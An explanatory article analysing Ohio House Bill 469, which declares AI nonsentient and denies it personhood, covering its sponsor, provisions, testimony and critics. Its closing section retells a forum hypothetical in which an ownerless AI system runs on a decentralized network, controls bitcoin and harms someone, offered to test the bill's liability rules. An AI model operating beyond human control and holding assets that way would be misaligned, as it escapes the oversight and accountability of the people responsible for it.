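# Thaddeus Claggett's Ohio House Bill 469: declaring AI nonsentient and barring AI personhood

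## Who is Thaddeus Claggett, and why did he propose the bill?

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469 (HB 469) in the Ohio House of Representatives on September 23, 2025. The bill would declare artificial intelligence (AI) systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from marrying, holding company office or owning property. It would also make people and companies, never the AI system itself, responsible for harm the system causes.

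Claggett is a Republican from Newark, in Licking County, and chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee, where the bill is pending. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, the bill as introduced, lists him as the only sponsor, so he has made most of the case for it in the legislature.

### A building contractor in the House

The Ohio House of Representatives' *Thaddeus J. Claggett Biography*, written during his first term, describes him as a civil engineer and president of Claggett & Sons, a fourth-generation commercial and industrial construction contractor. He was also president of the county library board and a director of a local council of the National Federation of Independent Business, which lobbies for small firms. The Reporting Project's *Meet the candidate*, a profile from his 2024 campaign, when he was 53, says his family has lived on the same street in Newark for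 130 years.

Claggett entered the Ohio House by defeating a fellow Republican, the incumbent Mark Fraizer, in the primary of August 2, 2022. He won 58.0% of the vote (4,034 to 2,924), according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio House of Representatives District 68*. His only opponent in the general election that November was a write-in candidate, who took 595 votes. Claggett took office on January 1, 2023, representing the 68th district, which covers central and western Licking County. In 2024 he defeated a Democrat, Michael E. Smith, with 58.9% of the vote.

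Claggett won re-election on November 3, 2026, even as Republicans fell from 65 of the 99 House seats to 53. He can file HB 469 again in January 2027 if it does not pass by the end of 2026, when the two-year term of the General Assembly, Ohio's legislature, ends and its unpassed bills lapse. Ohio allows a representative four consecutive terms, according to Ballotpedia, and the coming one will be his third, so he could serve until the end of 2030. Re-election does not guarantee him the committee chair, which has given him much of his influence over AI policy.

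State Affairs' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws* (2025) reported that about 15 AI-related measures were before that committee. One of them, supported by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, would stop state agencies and local governments from restricting the use of computing resources. Claggett predicted that many of the 15 would get out of committee. By June 2026 he also sat on a select committee on data centers.

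HB 469 is the only AI bill among the seven Claggett has sponsored as lead author in the current term. The others listed in the Ohio House of Representatives' *Thaddeus J. Claggett Legislation* cover subjects such as water districts, handguns in government buildings, labor agreements on public works and an extra judge for Licking County. He has also cosponsored bills for a commission on frontier technologies and quantum computing, and for a "regulatory sandbox", which usually lets firms try out new products with some rules waived. His record does not suggest hostility to new technology, and he has spoken of both AI's "tremendous potential as a tool" and its potential for harm.

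### Persons who feel nothing, and animals that feel

The title of HB 469 joins sentience and legal personhood, which the law ordinarily keeps apart. A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Every human being, or "natural person", is a legal person, but so is a corporation, which can sign a lease even though it has no feelings.

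Sentience is the capacity to feel or have experiences, such as pain. A dog is sentient but is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or sue someone who hurts it.

"Consciousness" has a less settled meaning than "sentience". Philosophers often use it for subjective experience in general, a meaning very close to sentience, but others reserve it for something more demanding. Cory Scott, who heads the Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection at Cleveland State University, used it in the more demanding sense, to mean "autonomy, reflective thought, self-awareness". He urged lawmakers to replace "sentience" with "consciousness" in the bill because animals are sentient too, yet nobody would trust them with important decisions, as the reporter Nick Evans (2025) relayed in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. HB 469 leaves "nonsentient" undefined, but its proposed section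 1357.02 also denies AI systems consciousness and self-awareness, so the bill rules out reflection as well as feeling.

The corporation and the dog also show that sentience and legal personhood don't depend on each other. A legislature could decide that AI systems feel nothing and still make them legal persons for convenience, as legislatures did long ago with companies. It could also conclude that some AI system does feel and still treat it as property, like the dog. Claggett therefore needs separate arguments for declaring AI nonsentient and for denying it personhood, and the reasons he has given support one better than the other.

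### The practical reasons

Claggett spoke for the bill before his own committee at its first hearing, on October 21, 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*, the official list of witnesses, lists him as a proponent. He has also given reporters his reasons for proposing the bill, three of which are practical.

Claggett's first reason for the bill is responsibility in court. After a committee hearing in November 2025, he complained of "the intrusion of fake systems that portray human activity" and said Ohio's courts are not yet ready for it. He said the courts must be able to say that it is "the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". Evans, who reported these remarks, summed up the bill as an attempt to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defense.

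If the law recognized an AI system as a person, a company could put the system in charge of approving loans, for example. If the system cheated customers, the company could argue that the wrong was the system's own, much as a parent company may disclaim the debts of a subsidiary. The customers would then have a claim against a defendant that might own nothing. Denying the system personhood removes this particular way of avoiding liability, because the only parties left to sue are people and ordinary companies.

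No Ohio court has to recognize an AI system as a person today, so this part of the argument is about a future loophole. The more immediate problem is deciding which human should pay when an AI system causes harm. Claggett told Evans that the developer of sound software should not: "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software". That covers the two easy cases, a faulty product and a user with bad intentions. It doesn't settle who should pay when a system that passed its tests causes harm that neither its maker nor its user intended or foresaw. With software that learns from data, this is the case most likely to reach a judge.

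His second practical reason concerns marriage, the part of the bill that got him mocked on late-night television. Fox News reported that Claggett worries an AI system married to a human could gain a spouse's powers over that person's money and medical care, for instance through a power of attorney. He does not expect many such marriages, and in February 2026 he told the Statehouse News Bureau (*AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills*, 2026) that the bill was more about keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions than about chatbot marriages.

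This concern has some merit, but marriage is only one way to get those powers. A power of attorney is a document that authorizes one person to act for another, and people sign them in favor of children, friends and lawyers as well as spouses. Marriage adds a default, because doctors commonly turn to the husband or wife when a patient cannot speak and has signed nothing. A ban on marrying AI would remove that default, but preventing someone from naming a chatbot in the document depends on the denial of personhood, which is the broader provision and matters more for this purpose.

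To show that his concern was not fanciful, Claggett read Evans a social media post from his phone about a Japanese woman who "marries her AI boyfriend, the world's first AI marriage". "It's actually happened, okay?" he said. The woman may well have held a ceremony, but she could not have legally married a chatbot. Under Japan's Civil Code, a marriage takes effect only when the couple notify the authorities under the Family Register Act, and a chatbot cannot be a party to that notification. The story is weak evidence for Claggett's concern about spousal powers, because the AI gained no power over the woman's money or medical care.

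It is better evidence that some people want such relationships, as a survey by the marketing firm Fractl, cited by Fox News, also suggests. In that survey, 22% of users said they had formed an emotional connection with a chatbot, 3% considered one a romantic partner, and 16% had wondered whether the AI they were talking to was sentient. A marketing firm's poll is weak evidence of how common these attachments are, and an attachment is very different from a legal claim. HB 469 would not prevent the attachment or the ceremony, but would only deny the ceremony legal effect in Ohio.

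Claggett's third practical reason is timing. He wants the rules in place before AI becomes part of daily life, or, as he told CyberGuy, a technology column carried by Fox News, "before these developments can outpace regulation and bad actors start exploiting legal loopholes". He wants Ohio law to leave no doubt about AI's legal status, however advanced the technology becomes. *Ohio House Bill 469*, an analysis posted on an online forum, quotes the bill's definition of AI, which applies regardless of labels such as "artificial general intelligence" or "artificial superintelligence", terms for systems that would match or exceed human ability.

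Early legislation has an advantage, because it is easier to withhold a status before anyone has it than to take it away once companies have built contracts and ownership structures around it. The drawback is that lawmakers must write rules for systems they have not seen. This is a small problem for liability, since the principle that somebody must pay does not depend on how the machine works. It is a larger problem for the declaration that AI is nonsentient, which is a factual claim about machines that do not exist yet.

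### The image of God

Claggett's reason for making that statement anyway is religious. He told Evans that he wants the bill to separate sentient things from those that "will forever and always be non-sentient". He sees a fundamental difference between humanity and any synthetic intelligence, however well developed, and described it with the Latin phrase *imago dei*, "image of God". The phrase refers to the first chapter of Genesis, where God creates human beings in his own image. On this view, human beings have their standing because God made them that way, and engineering cannot reproduce it.

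He illustrated the point with a donkey, saying that an ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". The comparison recalls the story of Balaam in the Book of Numbers, in which God enables a donkey to speak and she reproaches her master for beating her, though Claggett may not have had that passage in mind. His argument is that a chatbot's ability to talk like a person doesn't establish anything about its nature.

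Many nonreligious people would also agree that fluent speech is poor evidence of an inner life, especially in a system trained on human writing. The example of Balaam's donkey supports the claim that a talking machine is not human, but not the claim that it cannot feel, which is what "nonsentient" asserts. Donkeys feel pain whether or not they can speak, and Balaam's donkey complained about being beaten.

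The appeal to the image of God has a similar problem with personhood. If only beings made in God's image could be legal persons, corporations would have to lose their status too, and Claggett, who is president of an incorporated family firm, doesn't propose that. The doctrine can support his narrower claim that an AI system should never have the standing of a *natural* person, with a human being's rights, including the right to marry. That may be the most important reason for the bill to voters and legislators who share his faith, but it gives others no reason to support it.

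The practical reasons for the bill don't require declaring AI nonsentient either. Ohio holds dog owners liable for injuries their dogs cause without declaring dogs nonsentient. A court could likewise hold a company responsible for its AI system whether or not the system was sentient, even if experts disagreed about it. The sentience declaration is therefore the part of HB 469 that depends most on Claggett's religious conviction, while the liability rules would be the easiest to justify without that conviction.

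### State law or one national system

Claggett wanted to settle the matter in Ohio, which put him in conflict with leaders of his own party in Washington. In November 2025, Republicans in the U.S. House were considering a provision to block state AI regulation, which they might attach to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The Senate had removed a ten-year version from a budget bill earlier that year. President Trump and AI industry leaders favored federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. They argued that state rules are onerous and weaken the United States in its competition with China.

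Claggett was among 280 state lawmakers of both parties who signed a letter to Congress expressing "strong opposition" to a blanket ban, which they warned would "abruptly cut off active democratic debate in statehouses". Several other Ohio Republicans signed it, as did Christine Cockley, a Democrat from Columbus. Claggett told State Affairs that AI would be used against Ohioans, that the courts needed to be prepared for it, and that he would not stand by and "allow Ohioans to be damaged by AI in criminals' hands".

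He partly agreed with the president's position. He said he did not disagree with "having one system for the nation on some of the stuff", and that he tended to agree "in the macro-philosophical sense". He also welcomed some federal legislation, but observed that the states had been quicker to put up guardrails. These views are reasonably consistent if he objects to the timing. He could then accept a national rule that replaced Ohio's, but not a national ban on state rules that left Ohio without one while Congress decided.

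His example of criminals using AI doesn't closely match HB 469, which deals mainly with civil status and civil liability. How much of the bill a federal law would override would depend on that law's wording. States have long governed marriage, property and the chartering of companies, and Congress could regulate AI developers without changing those rules. The liability provisions seem more likely to be overridden, because the companies that want a single national standard want it mainly to avoid fifty different sets of duties and lawsuits.

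## What would House Bill 469 change in Ohio law?

HB 469 would add a new chapter, 1357, to the Ohio Revised Code, the state's collected statutes. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reports that Ohio had no substantial AI regulations in November 2026. But the state's general laws on marriage, companies and defective products already apply to people who use AI, and already rule out an AI spouse or corporate director. The bill's liability rules would change Ohio law more than its rules on AI's status would, although the wording often leaves it unclear how much.

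The Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* shows that the text Claggett introduced in September 2025 is still the current version. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) explains that text to legislators on behalf of the Legislative Service Commission, the nonpartisan office that drafts bills for the General Assembly.

### AI systems and persons

Section 1357.01 defines AI as "any software, machine, or system" that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning or problem solving, and produce outputs by computation. The computation can use a data-driven algorithm, as a chatbot does, or "rules-based logic", meaning instructions that a programmer wrote by hand. The definition arguably covers tax-preparation software and chess programs from the 1990s.

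This breadth does little harm in the sections on status, since nobody is seeking legal personhood for tax software. It matters more in the sections on liability and safety, where a shop with an old accounting program could have the same duties as a bank with an autonomous trading system.

Section 1357.02 declares AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state", overriding any law to the contrary. It also denies them "any form of legal personhood". The declaration would bind Ohio's courts and agencies, so a judge could not grant a chatbot legal protection based on evidence that it suffers. It would not bind scientists or a later General Assembly, which could repeal it. None of the bill's other sections refers to the declaration, so they would work the same way without it.

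The denial of personhood would close a mostly theoretical gap. Ohio's corporation law, *Chapter 1701* of the Ohio Revised Code, defines "person" as including, "without limitation", human beings, corporations, partnerships and limited liability companies. AI systems are not on the list, but the words "without limitation" mean a lawyer could argue for adding them. HB 469 would rule out that argument by expressly excluding AI systems.

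### Marriage

Ohio already limits marriage to persons. *Section 3101.01* of the Ohio Revised Code allows only "male persons" and "female persons" to marry, subject to rules on age, kinship and existing marriages. The section still requires one man and one woman, but Ohio has been unable to enforce that rule since the U.S. Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. That decision protects couples of two human beings, so it does not entitle a chatbot to a marriage license.

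Section 1357.03 would mainly add a rule on recognizing marriages from elsewhere. States ordinarily accept marriages that were valid where the couple married. If another state or country someday allowed people to marry AI systems, Ohio would have an explicit statute for refusing to treat the AI as a spouse. The section also covers domestic partnerships and unions between two AI systems.

HB 469 would make an attempted marriage to an AI system void, which means the law would treat the marriage as never having existed. Neither the human partner nor the officiant would face a fine or jail under the bill, which creates no crime. Press accounts made this part of the bill sound harsher. Fox News reported that the bill would "make it illegal for AI systems to be treated like people" and that it included a ban on marrying AI.

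### Company office and property

Section 1701.56 of the Ohio Revised Code requires corporate directors to be "natural persons of at least eighteen years of age", so a corporation already cannot lawfully put a chatbot on its board. Section 1357.04 of the bill would extend this bar beyond directors to officers, managers and anyone in a "similar role", and would apply it to all legal entities, including partnerships. Any appointment of an AI to one of these roles would be void.

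The section does not address business done in the meantime. If a company named an AI system as its chief purchasing officer and the system ordered $50,000 of steel, the bill would not settle whether the company had to pay the supplier. A court would probably hold the company to the order under ordinary principles of agency, because the company had presented the system as able to act for it.

Section 1357.04 would void the appointment of an AI system as an "officer", "director" or "manager", or to a "similar role". Listing "manager" beside "officer" and "director" suggests a person who helps govern a company, such as the manager of a limited liability company. The section does not mention employees, although BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that AI systems could not "directly manage human employees" under the bill. A court could read "similar role" more widely and apply it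 to software that hires, schedules and disciplines warehouse workers, but voiding an appointment fits a formal post much better than a scheduling program. Nothing in the bill expressly stops a company from using AI for non-managerial work, such as answering customers, writing code or paying invoices.

Section 1357.05 denies AI systems the legal capacity to own, control or hold title to property, including bank accounts, intellectual property and digital assets. It attributes all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" an AI system to the person responsible for its development, deployment or operation. The word "managed" implies that AI systems may still handle money and other assets for their owners.

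The bill leaves open which human gets an asset made with AI. One company may develop a system, a second deploy it on a website and a third use it to design a logo, and the bill sets no order of priority among them. Terms of service now usually settle such questions by assigning the output to the customer, but the bill does not specify whether those contracts would override section 1357.05. Federal law governs copyrights and patents, so an Ohio statute could not determine whether the logo has a copyright at all.

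### Who pays for harm

Section 1357.08 voids any attempt to hold an AI system itself liable. Section 1357.06 divides responsibility among humans and companies. Its first part makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any "direct or indirect harm" from the system's operation, output or recommendation, whether that party used the system as intended or misused it. Its second part allows courts to hold developers and manufacturers liable if a defect in design, construction or instructions causes the harm. They are not liable for someone else's misuse without proof of negligence or a design defect.

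The bill's definitions make this division unclear. An owner is anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system, which includes its developer. On a literal reading, a claimant could sue the developer as an owner under the first part without proving a defect. The second part would then give developers very little protection, although Claggett has said he does not want to blame them for other people's misuse. A court could avoid that result by stressing the words "who directed or employed the AI", which describe a customer better than a developer. That seems the more sensible reading, but it is unclear from the grammar whether those words limit "owner" or only "user".

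The bill does not define "user". The term could mean the company that subscribes to a service, the employee who types the instruction, or a member of the public who asks a company's chatbot a question. The summary in Strohacker's analysis describes the bill as holding users liable, while the detailed discussion refers to "the user or owner". Neither the analysis nor the bill explains how a court should choose between the user and the owner, or whether a claimant may recover from both.

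The bill also leaves unclear whether owners are liable only when they are at fault. Taken alone, the first part of section 1357.06 imposes strict liability, so an owner pays for harm however careful it was. But section 1357.07 requires owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over systems that could affect welfare, property or public safety, and provides that failing to do so "may constitute negligence". Negligence would hardly matter if owners always had to pay. Judges would have to decide whether careful owners are liable too, which is probably the question in the bill with the most money at stake.

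Whether section 1357.06 imposes strict liability or requires fault also matters when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended or foresaw. Under strict liability, the owner or user would pay, but if the section requires fault, the victim may recover nothing. The bill defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviors that arise from a system's complex internal algorithms and that its creators did not program. Strohacker notes in a footnote that the term appears nowhere else in the bill, so the definition does not settle who pays for harm from such behavior.

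For developers and manufacturers, the bill refers to existing "principles of product liability". Under *Section 2307.73* of the Ohio Revised Code (2023), a claimant must already show that a manufacturer's product was more likely than not defective, for example in its construction, design or warnings. The Ohio Product Liability Act, which contains this rule and replaced older judge-made product liability law, defines a product as "tangible personal property" in *Section 2307.71*. A warehouse robot fits that definition, but a chatbot that a customer reaches through a web browser does not clearly fit it.

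A lawsuit over a 2019 highway crash shows the trouble this can cause. A driver switching between the Uber and Lyft apps ran into the back of Edward Deditch's car, and Deditch sued both companies for designing apps that distracted drivers. Lyft agreed that its app was not a "product", but argued that the Act had abolished his claim anyway. If Lyft was right, Deditch could not sue under either the Act or the older law. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Certification of a Question of Law* (2025), Judge J. Philip Calabrese found no Ohio decision on this question for apps, software, computer code or websites, and referred it to the Supreme Court of Ohio. The court's *Case Announcements* (2026) show that it declined to answer, and Bloomberg Law's *Split Ohio High Court Won’t Intervene in Uber, Lyft Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the vote was 4–3.

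HB 469 could fill this gap for AI. It treats anyone who makes or sells an AI system "or its physical apparatus, if any" as a manufacturer, and the words "if any" suggest that software alone counts. The definition would also make resellers manufacturers, whereas the existing Act treats manufacturers and suppliers separately. If software does count, people injured by defective AI software would have a clearer route to compensation than Deditch had. But a court could equally read "consistent with principles of product liability" as importing the Act's limits, including the requirement that a product be tangible. A sentence stating that AI software is a product would remove the doubt.

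Meeker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, found no direct fiscal effect on the state or local governments and suggested that the bill might make AI liability cases somewhat easier for courts to decide. That suggestion is plausible when a company blames its chatbot, but much less so when the case depends on who the "user" was.

### Safety duties without a regulator

Section 1357.09 would require developers, manufacturers and owners to "prioritize safety mechanisms". Regular evaluations or risk assessments "may be required", but the section does not identify who could require them. No agency would receive power to write standards, inspect systems or impose fines.

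Section 1357.12 has the same weakness. After an incident involving significant bodily harm, death or major property damage, owners or developers must "promptly notify the relevant authorities" and comply with any investigation. The section sets no specific deadline and no penalty for failing to report, and it does not identify the authorities. A hospital whose diagnostic software contributed to a death might reasonably call the police, the health department or the attorney general. Because the duty falls on "owners or developers", each might assume the other had reported the incident.

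These duties would therefore matter mainly in lawsuits, where a claimant could point to a missing risk assessment as evidence of carelessness. Section 1357.10 would help the claimant by providing that calling a system "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" does not by itself reduce anyone's liability. In AI research, "aligned" commonly describes a system that pursues the goals its makers or users intend. "Value locked" suggests a system whose goals cannot change. A company could still present its test results as evidence that it had been careful.

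The same section, which is about labels, makes owners responsible for "demonstrating adequate safety features and risk controls". In an ordinary lawsuit, the claimant has to prove that the defendant was careless. If "demonstrating" means proving in court, HB 469 would make a substantial change by shifting that burden to AI owners.

### Reaching a parent company

Companies can limit their losses by putting a risky business into a subsidiary. If the subsidiary cannot pay a judgment, the parent ordinarily does not have to. Courts make exceptions by "piercing the corporate veil", which means disregarding the legal separation and making the people or companies behind the subsidiary pay. In *Minno v. Pro-Fab*, the Supreme Court of Ohio (2009) confirmed that judges must apply a three-part test, which it had set out in 1993 and revised in 2008.

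The claimant must first show that the defendant controlled the company so completely that it had no separate mind, will or existence. Second, the defendant must have used this control to commit a certain kind of wrong against the claimant. The 1993 version of this requirement, as summarized in Vorys' *Client Alert* (2008), covered fraud and illegal acts, and the 2008 revision added "a similarly unlawful act". Third, the claimant must have suffered a loss as a result. All three are necessary, as the law firm KJK explains, and claimants often fail on the second. For example, the Ohio Court of Appeals (2023) refused to make an individual pay damages owed by a company called Rebound because there was too little evidence that he had used his control of it for fraud or a similar wrong.

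Section 1357.11 has its own list for violations of the new chapter. A parent company, controlling entity or "key stakeholder" has no veil-piercing liability unless the claimant demonstrates any one of these:

- somebody intentionally underfunded an AI subsidiary or shell company to evade paying damages;
- somebody used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI;
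- the parent, controlling entity or stakeholder directly controlled AI development, deployment or risk decisions while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

The list looks easier to satisfy than the existing test because the claimant needs to make only one of the showings. But the section makes a showing necessary for liability without specifying whether it is sufficient. A judge could treat the list as a replacement for the three-part test, which would help victims, or as an additional requirement, which would protect parent companies more than current law does. A sponsor who wants companies held responsible for their AI systems presumably intends the list to replace the test, and the bill should make that explicit.

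Strohacker's analysis goes further than the bill's text, stating that parent companies "may only be held liable" if a claimant shows one of the three. The section limits liability only "under the doctrine of piercing the corporate veil". A parent that itself deploys or operates an AI system is an owner under the bill, and a claimant could sue it directly without piercing the veil. The section's last part prevents companies from using exemptions elsewhere in Ohio law to evade responsibility for direct harm from AI.

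### A $200,000 mistake

Suppose a Columbus property manager who collects rent for landlords buys an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to pay repair bills. The agent pays $200,000 of one landlord's money to a stranger who sent a false invoice. The landlord can try to recover the money from the stranger, who has disappeared, but section 1357.08 bars the landlord from suing the agent. The landlord can use section 1357.06 only if "harm", another word the bill does not define, includes lost money. This example assumes for now that it does.

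If the cause was misuse, such as a bookkeeper telling the agent to skip its invoice checks, the property manager is liable as owner and the bookkeeper may be liable as user. The developer is not liable unless the landlord proves negligence or a design defect. The result would usually be the same under existing law, since employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work.

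A claim for poor supervision would also be against the property manager. If the manager let the agent make payments of any size without human approval, the landlord could cite section 1357.07 and argue that the manager had failed to guard against a foreseeable risk through proper oversight. Ohio negligence law and the management contract probably allow a similar claim already, but the statute would make the duty to supervise harder to dispute.

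A design defect complicates the case. If the agent accepted new bank details from any email, and the property manager had followed the instructions exactly, the property manager would still owe the landlord $200,000 on the strict reading of section 1357.06 and would have to try to recover it from the developer. Existing product liability law would not help, even if software were a product. Section 2307.71 of the Ohio Revised Code limits "harm" to death, physical injury, serious emotional distress and physical damage to other property, and states that "Economic loss is not 'harm.'" Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 2307.79* (2023), a claimant can recover economic loss from a manufacturer in addition to damages for harm, but this case involves no such harm.

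*Section 2307.72* of the Ohio Revised Code (2001) still allows other kinds of claim for purely economic losses. The property manager would chiefly have to sue on the purchase contract, in which the developer may have capped its liability at the price of the software. HB 469 would improve the manager's position only if "harm" has a wider meaning in the new chapter than in the existing Act. If the meaning is the same, section 1357.06 would not cover the lost $200,000 in any of these situations, and the landlord too would again have to rely mainly on contract and negligence law.

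Finally, suppose the developer is liable but has only $5,000 in the bank, and its parent company set it up to avoid paying claims. Under current law, the property manager would have to satisfy all three parts of the veil-piercing test. Under the more generous reading of section 1357.11, it would have to prove only that the parent underfunded the developer on purpose. The evidence would probably be in the parent's emails and accounts, which the property manager could obtain only through a lawsuit. If it could not prove the purpose, it would bear nearly the whole loss, despite having used the agent as instructed.

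## Who supported or opposed the bill, and what became of it?

An AI safety group and the founder of a small AI company supported HB 469, while a trade association whose members include leading AI firms opposed it. The bill had three hearings in the autumn of 2025 but no recorded vote, and it will probably lapse at the end of 2026.

The public mostly heard about the marriage clause. Stephen Colbert joked on *The Late Show* in October 2025, "No wonder he's against technology, his name is 200 years old." Claggett took the joke well and, according to Evans, readily agreed that the clause was "amusing". The witnesses at his committee spoke more about who pays when AI causes harm.

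### Three hearings

Claggett was the only listed witness on October 21, 2025. Signal Ohio quoted him that week as saying, "Humans are responsible, humans are liable before the court." It wrote that the bill could have serious implications for the companies behind ChatGPT and Meta AI, because both products faced accusations of contributing to users' deaths. It also described developers as the party responsible for any harm, which simplifies the bill's division of liability.

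The Ohio House of Representatives' official hearing record, *House Bill 469*, shows that both witnesses on November 4 supported the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of The Alliance for Secure AI, said the liability rules would close "a dangerous loophole". He was concerned that a corporation could deploy an AI agent, let it cause financial or physical harm, and then deny responsibility.

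John Crisp, an information security officer who founded the Toledo company FalconForge AI, agreed but wanted the state to go further. The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025) quotes him saying that every algorithm has "a human author, a human deployer, and a human beneficiary". He asked for state standards on whether humans can read a system's reasoning, for checks on the accuracy and human consequences of its output, and for mandatory audit trails that record which person made each decision, when, and based on what data.

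Crisp's audit trail would fill a gap in HB 469, which makes owners and users responsible but doesn't require them to keep the records that would help an injured person prove a case. Crisp said his own company's systems already have to make their reasoning legible to humans, so a mandate would probably cost his company less than it would cost competitors.

Three witnesses testified on November 13. David Edmonson of the trade association TechNet opposed the bill. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University and Stephanie Stock of Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom, a group known for opposing vaccine mandates, testified as "interested parties". Ohio committees use that label for witnesses who register neither for nor against a bill.

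### Does existing law already cover AI?

TechNet argued that the liability provisions posed "an existential risk" for developers and were unnecessary, because product liability law already covers negligent or defective design. It said separate rules for AI would only add uncertainty and lawsuits. Scott, however, said product liability law generally does not cover software, because software is not tangible personal property.

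Scott's description fits Ohio better because the question raised by the Uber and Lyft case is still open. People can still sue over bad software for negligence or breach of contract, but that is a weaker assurance than TechNet gave.

TechNet's two claims are also hard to reconcile. If existing law already made developers pay for defective AI, a provision applying "principles of product liability" to them would add little and would hardly threaten their existence. The threat comes from the bill's other liability rule, under which a court could treat a developer as an "owner" and make it pay without proof of a defect. TechNet has a good argument against that rule. It is also right about uncertainty, at least until the bill defines "user".

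Scott acknowledged that covering software would be a "significant burden" for any software company and potentially prohibitive for open-source developers, who publish their code for anyone to use and change. He asked for an exemption for them. A volunteer who gives software away has no sales revenue to pay a judgment and little control over what others do with the code. But large companies also release AI models openly, and exempting everything open-source would protect them too. An exemption limited to noncommercial developers would fit his reason better.

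He also found the duty to "prioritize safety mechanisms" too abstract and suggested requiring companies to disclose how they modeled risk during development. A court can check much more easily whether a company made a disclosure than whether it gave safety enough priority.

Finally, Scott suggested borrowing from the GUARD Act, a U.S. Senate bill that would require AI systems to regularly disclose that they are not human. He thought this could help "break the illusion of consciousness" that builds up over long chatbot use. Such reminders would probably help someone growing attached to a chatbot more than a declaration in the Ohio Revised Code would.

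### Spellcheck, smart contracts and bionic limbs

TechNet said the bill's definition of AI could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software". Scott made the same point, giving spellcheck and GPS navigation as examples.

In *Married to the Wrong Idea*, the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, also warned that Ohio could end up treating smart contracts as void, because section 1357.05 bars AI systems from controlling property. Smart contracts are programs that hold digital assets and transfer them automatically when set conditions are met, and some have no single owner once they are running.

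That reading goes too far, since the section assigns the assets to a person and does not cancel transactions. But the assignment creates a different problem. If a program holds a buyer's deposit until the seller delivers, the section, read literally, could attribute the deposit to the program's developer, which can't be what Claggett intends.

The Consumer Choice Center also feared for free speech. Part of this fear rests on a misreading, because the bill bars AI systems from serving as company officers and managers, not from serving "in any capacity". The group's more practical points are that small creators may avoid AI tools if they must answer for every output, and that companies may collect more user data to prove they kept "proper oversight".

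Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon, who direct the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, raised a less likely problem in their newspaper commentary *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025). They asked whether a veteran with an AI-driven artificial limb could still legally marry in Ohio. The veteran almost certainly could, because the bill defines "person" to include every natural person, and wearing an AI system does not turn a human being into one. The example still shows how much the bill relies on judges to read its definitions sensibly.

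Claggett told Evans after the November hearing that he had heard the feedback and that amendments were coming. He planned in particular to "tighten up that language" defining AI.

### May a legislature decide what machines feel?

A narrower definition would not have satisfied critics of the declaration that AI is nonsentient. Alexander and Simon think today's systems are unlikely to be conscious and agree that people should not be able to marry chatbots. They took the marriage clause more seriously than Colbert did, citing a survey of about 1,000 high school students in which 19% said they or someone they knew had been in a romantic relationship with an AI.

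They object that whether AI has feelings is a question of fact. The law stops people from marrying animals without denying that animals feel, and it could treat AI the same way. They contrast HB 469 with the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law on when a person is legally dead. That act leaves the tests to accepted medical standards, which doctors can update without new legislation. HB 469 would declare AI nonsentient regardless of any test results.

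Tony Rost, who directs The Harder Problem, made a similar case in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review in June 2026. He concedes that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance of AI with some form of "inner experience" within a decade. AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness, so the survey is poor evidence of what will happen, but it is better evidence that people in the field consider the question open.

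Rost mainly objects that HB 469 and similar bills contain no way to revisit the question. He proposes a sunset clause, under which the law would expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. At a minimum, he wants a review to begin automatically if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

He also warns that a legal declaration can discourage research without forbidding it. He cites the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its funding to promote gun control. The amendment did not ban research on gun violence, but by his account funding for that research fell 96 percent. The parallel is loose, as he partly admits, because HB 469 does not change anyone's research budget.

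The best reply to these critics is that a legislature can repeal its own laws. Claggett may believe that AI will "forever and always" be nonsentient, but the bill does not include those words, and they could not bind a later General Assembly if it did. Legislatures also often assign legal status without settling the underlying facts, as they did for corporations.

This reply works well for the denial of personhood but less well for the declaration about sentience, because a legislature can settle AI's legal status without saying whether it has feelings. Repeal also takes a majority willing to act. If an AI system turned out to suffer, it could not vote or sue, and the companies that owned it might lobby against any change.

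With a sunset clause, those who wanted to keep the declaration would have to find a majority to renew it. Claggett would give up little if the clause applied only to section 1357.02. Ohio does not recognize AI systems as persons now, so they would not become persons when the section expired, and the liability rules would stay in force.

### The AI with a bitcoin wallet

The post *Ohio House Bill 469*, published on the forum LessWrong on November 2, 2025, repeats the worry about sentience and adds a case in which the bill might hurt human victims. In this hypothetical, an AI system's creator is anonymous or dead, and the system keeps running on a network of computers that no one person controls. The system harms someone, but it also controls several million dollars in bitcoin and says it would pay damages if a court ordered it to.

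Under HB 469, no court could give that order, because the system could neither bear liability nor own the bitcoin. With no human owner to sue, the victim would get nothing, even though the system would hand over the bitcoin if ordered to.

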